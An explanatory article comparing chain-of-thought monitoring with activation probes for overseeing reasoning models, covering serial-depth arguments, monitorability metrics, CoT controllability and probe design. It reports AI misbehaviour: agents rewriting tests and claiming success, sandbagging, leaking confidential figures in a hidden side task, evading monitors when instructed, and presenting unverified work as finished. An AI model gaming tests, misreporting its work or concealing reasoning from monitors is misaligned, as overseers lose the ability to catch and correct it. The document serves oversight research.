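# Reading a model's reasoning text and reading its activations: how the two complement each other

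## Two records of one computation: the written reasoning and the activations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes many numbers, called activations. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. Developers can save both the chain of thought and the activations as records of a run. People can check either record for signs that an AI system is cheating on a task, inserting bugs into code or obeying instructions planted in a web page. Anyone can read the chain of thought, since it is mostly in ordinary language, but reading the activations takes tools because they are lists of numbers.

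### From one token to the next

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, an imaginary transformer with 60 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might receive the text "The capital of France is".

The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of, say, 8,192 numbers from a lookup table learned in training. At the last position, "is", this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention compares the vector with those at earlier positions and brings over a weighted mixture of their content, which is how information about "capital" and "France" can reach "is". A small feed-forward network then computes a result from the vector at that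 position alone. Both parts add their results to the stream without overwriting it, so a result from layer 3 remains available at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it.

After layer 60, the network scores the final vector against every token in the vocabulary and converts the 100,000 scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get most of the probability here. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and feeds it in as the input for the next position. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token, so a 1,000-token chain of thought takes 1,000 forward passes. Each pass computes new activations: the residual vector after every layer, the attention weights and the values inside the feed-forward networks.

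Sampling a token discards nearly all of the information in the activations. One token chosen from 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. One residual vector of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits per number, holds 131,072 bits, and the stream takes a new value after each of the 60 layers. A model would have to write nearly 8,000 tokens for its text to carry as many bits as one vector. The gap is narrower in smaller networks but still large. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a test architecture with a vocabulary of 151,936 and vectors of 2,048 numbers, for which the same arithmetic gives about 17 bits per token and 32,768 bits per vector.

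These figures are upper limits. English is predictable, so a typical token carries far less than 17 bits, and there is no reason to think that a network uses all 131,072 bits of a vector. The activations are determined by the model's weights and the tokens so far, so anyone who has both can recompute them from a saved transcript, apart from small rounding differences. The activations can add unverbalized content, meaning intermediate results that the network has computed from the text but has not written down and may never write down.

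### Concepts as directions

Finding an intermediate result among 8,192 numbers requires some idea of how the network stores it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out the usual working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

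A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably uses many more concepts than that. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This makes the features harder to read from the activations than they would be if their directions were all at right angles.

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. We can represent French text, computer code and anger as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We store a situation by adding the arrows of the concepts present. We read it back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with each arrow and replacing negative results with zero. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), storing is x = Wf and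 reading is f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where f lists the strength of each concept, the columns of W are the arrows, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b is a learned offset, set to zero here.

| Concepts present | Stored vector | Read back (French, code, anger) |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single concept perfectly, because its overlap with the other two arrows is negative and the zeroing removes it. When two concepts are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and nothing is recovered. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at the same time. The example also shows why reading a vector one number at a time works poorly. The first coordinate is 1 for French and −0.5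 for either code or anger, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish code from anger.

The width a network needs also depends on the method used to read its features. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. Even so, people most often train simple linear readers on activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated triangles like the one above, along with pentagons and tetrahedrons, in very small networks, but says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

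### Why long reasoning passes through the text

The chain of thought is much smaller than the activations, which makes it look like a poor record. The argument for reading it anyway depends on the direction in which information can flow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument.

We can draw the computation as a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Information moves up within a column, and attention moves it right to later columns, but only at the same layer or higher. For example, when layer 20 works on position 500, it can use the vectors that entered layer 20 at positions 1 to 499, but nothing that layers 20 to 60 produced there. Information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through the sampled token, which enters the next column at the first layer. In *Chain of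 Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same argument, Korbak (2025) traced the path between two activations on a similar diagram and showed that it had to run through the visible tokens.

If each layer counts as one step of work, a path through the imaginary 60-layer model that avoids sampled tokens has at most 60 steps. Lengthening the prompt to 1,000 tokens gives the network 1,000 columns that work in parallel, but does not raise this limit. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of its own, a path can pass through all 60 layers, return to the first layer through a sampled token, and repeat, for up to 60,000 steps in all. Each return goes through a channel of about 17 bits that a person can read. The token need not carry the whole intermediate result, since later passes can still attend to the activations above earlier tokens. But they can only use those activations at the layer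 where they occur, which leaves only the layers above it for further work.

The limit therefore constrains serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before. Checking a thousand names against a list needs little depth because the checks can run in parallel. By contrast, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices in sequence when outcomes are partly random.

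Counting layers is a rough measure because it is unclear what counts as a layer. For example, a normalization step might or might not count, and attention could be one layer or several. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced the count with circuit depth. A circuit breaks the network's computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from input to output. They use the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Adding eight numbers, for instance, has depth 3, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the four sums in pairs, then the last two sums together. The opaque serial depth of a model is the length of the longest such chain that does not pass through anything a person can interpret, such as a token of text.

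Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Going from a single token to the maximum text length accounts for only 340 of the largest model's 11,662 steps, while doubling the number of layers would roughly double the depth.

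All of this assumes that sampled tokens are in fact readable, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to say when one may assume it. A token counts for them if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-made material, if developers have not since added outputs with no human meaning, and if they have not retrained the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Under that rule a whole run of textual reasoning, however long, has only the opaque depth of one forward pass. For a standard transformer they approximate this as

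depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens. For the imaginary model and a text of 131,072 tokens that comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. They found no open-source CoT model above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over recent years. (Their elementary operations differ from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not line up.)

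The rule counts tokens as readable even if training gradually turns the chain of thought into gibberish, because Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure they could apply before training starts. Low opaque depth therefore means that long reasoning has to leave a trace in the tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand that trace.

A model's measured depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, refines many tokens in parallel over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at no more than 608,016 if the states between passes are opaque and no more than 23,571 if they are readable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model.

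The argument also holds only for ordinary transformers. Latent reasoning, which replaces written tokens with vectors, removes the bottleneck. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some designs that loop through the same layers several times can also remove it, if later loops store results where earlier loops can read them. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, though Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

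### What the argument supports

Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, concluded from the flow of information that developers should monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior and avoid making it less useful for this purpose. They gave two reasons to expect such signs. The first is necessity, because some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning in some form. The second is propensity, because models tend to think out loud even when the task doesn't require it.

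They derive what they call the externalized reasoning property from necessity. The property is that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought." The grid supports the first claim. The second is an empirical bet that pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, also teaches it to use words roughly as people do. The architecture doesn't enforce this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could hide a computation in innocent-looking text so well that no one could detect it, and they expect that deliberate training would eventually produce a model that does.

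Even where both halves hold, the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and the incriminating part may be elsewhere. It also doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open whether the most serious harms need long reasoning, though they think many do, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They also expect the property to cover fewer tasks as models learn to do more within their activations. Propensity has no such theoretical backing. A model could lose the habit of writing out its reasoning through training, or suppress it when it has reason to expect that someone will read the text.

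Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, the training program scores the result, and the weights shift toward whatever led to high scores. In the basic version, the program scores only the final output, so training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to a good answer, "just like activations", as Korbak and colleagues put it. The text may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. But ungraded text also gets no direct reward for staying legible, and it stays in English because the model learned to write that way in pretraining.

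### Monitors and what to ask of them

The idea of checking a model's reasoning is older than reasoning models. Stanford AI Lab researchers have traced it to work in 2017 and 2018 on programs that write a rationale before giving an answer, and to a call in a 2021 agenda to monitor AI systems in use because tests on fixed cases miss rare failures. The term "chain of thought" came in 2022. Tamera Lanham proposed automated scanning of a model's reasoning in a blog post the same year. In November 2023, Naihin and colleagues tried it on AutoGPT, an early agent, and found that access to the agent's "thoughts" improved detection of unsafe actions. Little followed until OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The phrase "CoT monitoring" dates from March 2025.

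A CoT monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads the chain of thought and flags misbehavior. An activation monitor uses the activations instead. Either kind is measured by its true positive rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Both rates are needed, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehavior, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms are false.

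Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behavior from the record it is given. It depends on both the record and the monitor, so a better monitor can make the same text more monitorable. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose ways to measure it in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a demanding test for faithfulness, requiring that the activations encode what a written step states and that this encoding help cause the output. They also warn against treating different texts as the same record. A provider may release a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and the summary may omit hedging and backtracking that would be useful to a monitor.

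Faithfulness and monitorability are different properties, and Li and colleagues ran two small studies to show that evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, analyzed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the written step of identifying a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.051), but it suggests that the step contributed to the verdict. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. Even with this information, the jury's grades were exactly right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade. In one case it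 accepted an account of a buffer overflow that could not happen.

The second study, on factual questions with hints from a supposed authority, had the opposite result. A monitor correctly distinguished cases where the hint had changed the answer from cases where it had not, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, which makes the monitor's success less impressive.

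In the security study, Li and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that each detect one property from activations, to tell whether the model's reasoning included a given step. Given one transcript with the step and one without, the probes would rank the pair correctly 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the step. Classifiers that saw only the text of the same passages did about as well. The activations came from the model rereading its own reasoning, so the probes may have been detecting only the words in the text. An activation monitor that does no more than that is a roundabout way of reading the transcript. Reading activations is worth the trouble only if they contain something that the text leaves out.

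## What a monitor learns from the reasoning text

How much the text leaves out depends partly on who reads it and what they look for. AI agents write far more reasoning than people have time to check, so CoT monitors do most of the reading.

### From transcript to alarm

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program so that it passes its tests. The agent writes in its chain of thought that the bug is hard to find and that it could change the test to skip the failing case. It then changes the test and tells the user that the program works.

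The developer first decides which parts of this imaginary transcript the monitor receives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, compares three options. A CoT-only monitor receives the task and the chain of thought, so it would see the plan to change the test. An action-only monitor receives the task, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the final answer, so it would see the changed test and the claim of success. A full-context monitor receives all of this.

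The monitor can then answer a question in its prompt, such as whether the agent cheated on the tests, with a yes or no or with a score. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI describes using GPT-5.4 Thinking to search the chain of thought for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI also prompted the monitor to rate from 0 to 100 whether this reasoning seriously undermined the test.

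The developer turns scores into alarms by setting a threshold. If the agent described above scores 85, it triggers an alarm at a threshold of 70 but not at 90. A lower threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags more harmless transcripts. Alarms can also differ in urgency. OpenAI's production system for Astra gives each issue a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest priority.

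### What text offers

The chain of thought is useful to a monitor mainly because it can include the model's plan and reasons. Actions alone are often ambiguous. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers may look the same whether it lacks the skills or is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI expects action-only monitors to catch most highly destructive acts, since the acts themselves are evidence of misbehavior, but it considers sandbagging hard to establish without the reasoning.

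A written plan also helps a monitor when the action itself is visible. In tests of destructive actions, GPT-5.6 Sol described the files it planned to delete or change more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, and the score of the monitor that read only the chain of thought rose sharply. OpenAI notes that the destructive actions had become easier to see, but not necessarily more common.

When reasoning text triggers an alarm, the monitor can quote the sentence responsible, and an engineer can check it in context. This mattered after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. One of the outside researchers who investigated the breach said that a lack of chain-of-thought (CoT) transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation," according to Gizmodo. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports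 OpenAI's claim that its CoT monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

Developers can also start monitoring reasoning text for a kind of misbehavior without first collecting labeled examples of it. To train a probe on activations, they need examples with and without the property it should detect, and these are hard to find for something no model has done yet. To look for metagaming in text, OpenAI only had to describe it in a prompt. Developers still need labeled examples to measure how often such a monitor is right.

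The chain of thought is an incomplete record even of the model's visible actions. When its tools failed, GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned that the failure was temporary or planned to tell the user about it, but its final answer might then present unverified work as finished. The CoT-only monitor could not see that answer and missed many of these cases, which is a good reason to also show monitors the model's actions.

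### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues built a set of tests for monitors in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of that work, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. The evaluations come in three types:

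- Intervention evaluations change something about the task, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. (Researchers also use hints to test faithfulness.)
- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
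- Outcome-property evaluations use a property that the researchers can measure in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score for all three is g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag, or one minus the false positive rate. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and doesn't flag 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and flagging half of all cases at random gives 0.25.

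A high g-mean² doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct, because the metric doesn't depend on how rare misbehavior is. The monitor in the earlier example would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, even though more than half of its alarms were false.

In intervention evaluations, a single answer doesn't show whether the hint changed it, so the researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80% of the runs with the hint and 20% of those without. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint (0.6 / 0.8). The metric uses this ratio to adjust for the hinted answers the hint didn't cause.

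With so few runs, a hint that does nothing will still seem to have a positive effect about half the time. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, therefore use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the other 40% to calculate the score. This correction changed one of the original findings. By late in a training run, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, but the old method penalized monitors for failing to find a motive behind its ordinary mistakes. This made monitors seem to get worse at detecting sandbagging.

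OpenAI found that monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors given only actions and outputs in almost every setting. It judged most frontier reasoning models to be "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so." However, monitorability was very low in one test, which checked whether a user's suggested answer to a moral question had swayed the model.

Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform roughly as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, so developers can choose the smaller model to make monitoring easier. The smaller model needs more computation to reach the same performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax." The evidence for this tradeoff comes from a family of models that OpenAI trained once each, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the size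 of the tax is uncertain.

Questioning the model afterwards can also produce more text for the monitor. The researchers asked, for instance, whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave its new chain of thought to the monitor. This improved detection, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The new reasoning helped more than the answers that followed it. Giving the monitor more time to reason also improved detection, and did so more when the monitor could see the chain of thought than when it could see only actions.

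### Legibility and coverage as cheaper measures

Calculating g-mean² requires special tasks with known answers about the model's behavior. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures that need only a set of hard problems and a language model to grade the reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the chain of thought. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. The grader scores each from 0 to 4.

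Legibility and coverage scores can differ. Reasoning in a language other than the user's gets 0 for legibility, but it can get 4 for coverage if a translation would include every necessary step. A clear statement that the model is about to solve the problem, followed directly by the answer, would score well on legibility and badly on coverage.

Coverage doesn't require the text to include every trivial step. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that computes 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication but doesn't write it down. Its chain of thought is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it just as well.

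Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to difficult problems. On an easy problem, the model may not need its written reasoning, so the text could be a justification made up after the fact. When the model answers incorrectly, its text may be muddled because it couldn't solve the problem, which would reflect its ability more than its transparency.

The researchers checked the grader by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, depending on the type of damage. Removing paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility intact. They then tested five models from 2025 on four difficult benchmarks, and all five scored highly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, while Qwen3 235B was lowest on both, with 97.3% and 95.3%. Where coverage fell short, the chain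 of thought sometimes left out most of the calculations or never mentioned the final solution.

These scores come from models that have no particular reason to hide anything, and they can't establish faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues intend the two measures as an early warning for changes in training or architecture, to use alongside tests with deliberately evasive models.

Reports on newer models suggest that reasoning can stay fairly legible while becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which calls the model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models" even though its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation." The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than earlier OpenAI models' reasoning and contained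 more unclear phrases.

### How well models can control their reasoning

A monitor is less trustworthy if the model can control what its chain of thought contains, an ability researchers call CoT controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI released CoT-Control, a benchmark for measuring it, described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

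All 13 models in the first study scored poorly, between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often interpreted the instruction correctly and even wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning was harder to control. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to CoT monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

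When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had followed the instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. It was 23.2% for GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's generation, so the large jump is specific to Astra.

| Model | Compliance at 750–1,250 tokens | Compliance at about 5,000 tokens |
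|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | – |

The figures in the last column come from the GPT-5.6 card, which used a wider set of tasks, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but they do show how much chain length matters. The 15.4% from the first study is an overall score for chains of all lengths, so it is not directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%.

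UK AISI also found a large increase in its own test. Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its control again weakened when its reasoning was longer.

OpenAI's card gives two examples of this control. In one, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters throughout its chain of thought, as instructed. A monitor could still follow the calculation. In the other, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was about the nickname of a US official. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, then answered correctly. Its chain of thought contained nothing about how it reached the answer. But recalling a name takes little serial work, so the example doesn't show that Astra could do the same on a problem that needs long reasoning.

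CoT-Control is only a proxy for the real concern, that a model might conceal its reasoning for its own purposes, because writing in lowercase is a different skill from leaving out an incriminating thought. The benchmark may also understate how well models can control their reasoning text. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) identifies limitations in current controllability benchmarks and cites a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, whose title describes these evaluations as "very under-elicited", meaning that models can do more than the tests bring out. If so, earlier models may have had more control than their scores of a few percent suggest.

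### Astra's monitorability

OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and reported "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought (CoT) did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as reasoning got longer. A full-context monitor also did worse at most lengths, while an action-only monitor did better. Monitors that could see the CoT still did substantially better than those limited to actions. The drop is recent, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had similar CoT monitorability.

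Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three environments, including one with impossible coding tasks.

It remained in two others. One involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's own opinion to a medical question. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought appeared independent of that information. More reasoning text is little help to a monitor if it omits the influence the monitor is meant to detect.

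On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with more motivated reasoning, but does not regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra's better action-only scores come only partly from greater honesty. In some environments, its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another, researchers had given the models a hidden side task of leaking confidential figures. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same figures, but Astra scored better because it hid them less skillfully. In other cases, the monitor had misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol, for example by treating temporary shortcuts in its reasoning as cheating. A change in g-mean² can therefore reflect the model's honesty, its skill at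 hiding things or the monitor's mistakes, and telling which requires reading the transcripts.

OpenAI's tests under adversarial conditions found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, and was much better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI gives several reasons for interpreting these results cautiously. The evasion findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and do not show how often it would try this without being told to. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of whether it respects security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

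Low rates of misbehavior in tests can be weak evidence of alignment, because models may behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside organization that evaluated Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

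OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought. The finding fits the argument that long serial reasoning has to pass through the text, although the text may still leave out the incriminating part.

Models can also solve a growing set of tasks without written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, in a single forward pass, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition math problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent problem length is 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

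Astra is hard to compare with other companies' models. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work: the model has to need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text has to be readable and faithful, the monitor has to catch harmful behavior, and the text has to reveal something the actions don't. They audited the public disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company reported on all five, although at least one company reported on each condition. Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its own most powerful models. But most of the figures come from the companies' private evaluations, which use different methods and are hard for outsiders to repeat.

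OpenAI released Astra despite the decline. The company says that if future models show similar drops, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misaligned behavior with its current monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond its chain of thought. One alternative OpenAI is investigating is monitoring the model's activations.

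## What detectors trained on activations can find

Most activation monitors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. To build a probe for cheating on tests, for example, developers collect activations from runs in which the model cheated and runs in which it didn't, then train the probe to distinguish the two groups. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

### Building a linear probe

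The simplest kind is a linear probe. Its builders pick a layer, often near the middle of the network, run labeled examples through the model and save the activation vector h at one or more tokens. They then look for a direction w along which the examples with the property lie further out than the rest. One method, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes in its comparison of lie detectors, is to subtract one average from the other:

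w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation of the examples with the property, and μ₋ is the mean activation of the examples without it. The score of a new activation h is the dot product w·h.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose three runs with cheating give the activations (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 3), and three honest runs give (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is w = (3, 1). The cheating runs score 11, 13 and 18, and the honest ones score 4, 6 and 2. The means score 14 and 4, and a threshold halfway between, at 9, classifies all six runs correctly.

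Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It fits w together with an offset b, so that

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

comes out close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the others. If the fit happened to give w = (3, 1) and b = −9, the activation (4, 2) would get 0.993 and (1, 1) would get 0.007. Fitting helps when some coordinate varies a lot for unrelated reasons, because the fit can give that coordinate less weight.

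The probe scores each token in a transcript, and its builders have to combine those scores into one, which is called pooling. Say a new transcript has four tokens with activations (1, 1), (4, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 0). With w = (3, 1), they score 4, 14, 7 and 3. The average is 7, which is below the threshold of 9 and triggers no alarm, while the maximum is 14, which triggers one. Taking the maximum catches a brief lapse, but it also lets one stray token set off a false alarm.

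Developers set the final threshold using examples they kept out of training, and the choice depends on which mistakes are worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all traffic is harmless.

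### Long transcripts and more flexible probes

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on attacks they inserted into very long prompts made up mostly of harmless code. They also ran the probes on harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
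| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, best 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging the detector's scores failed almost completely because a few suspicious tokens barely change the mean of several hundred thousand scores. Taking the maximum of a moving average fixed this but caused false alarms.

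An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has one vector, q, for how much a token matters and another, v, for how suspicious the token is:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ)

The weights aⱼ add up to 1. If the probe gave the second token of the transcript above a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score would be 0.7 × 14 + 0.1 × (4 + 7 + 3) = 11.2, which is enough to raise an alarm. But in a very long prompt, hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still together receive most of the weight. Computing the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest result largely solves this. Training on long prompts also works, though it made training 22 times as expensive.

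Before pooling, a probe can also pass each activation through a small neural network, or MLP, which lets it learn patterns that no single direction can express. Suppose a property is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, but an MLP can separate them by computing the absolute difference between the coordinates, which is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. The added flexibility also makes the probe more able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

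None of these designs worked well against attackers who adapt. When a language model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the window-based probe that the team selected missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same prompts as text, missed 21%.

### Cheap, and independent of what the model writes

Probes need little compute because the model already produces the activations, so a probe adds only a few small calculations per token. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to use a language model as a classifier. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. It is therefore practical for developers to run a probe on every token of every conversation.

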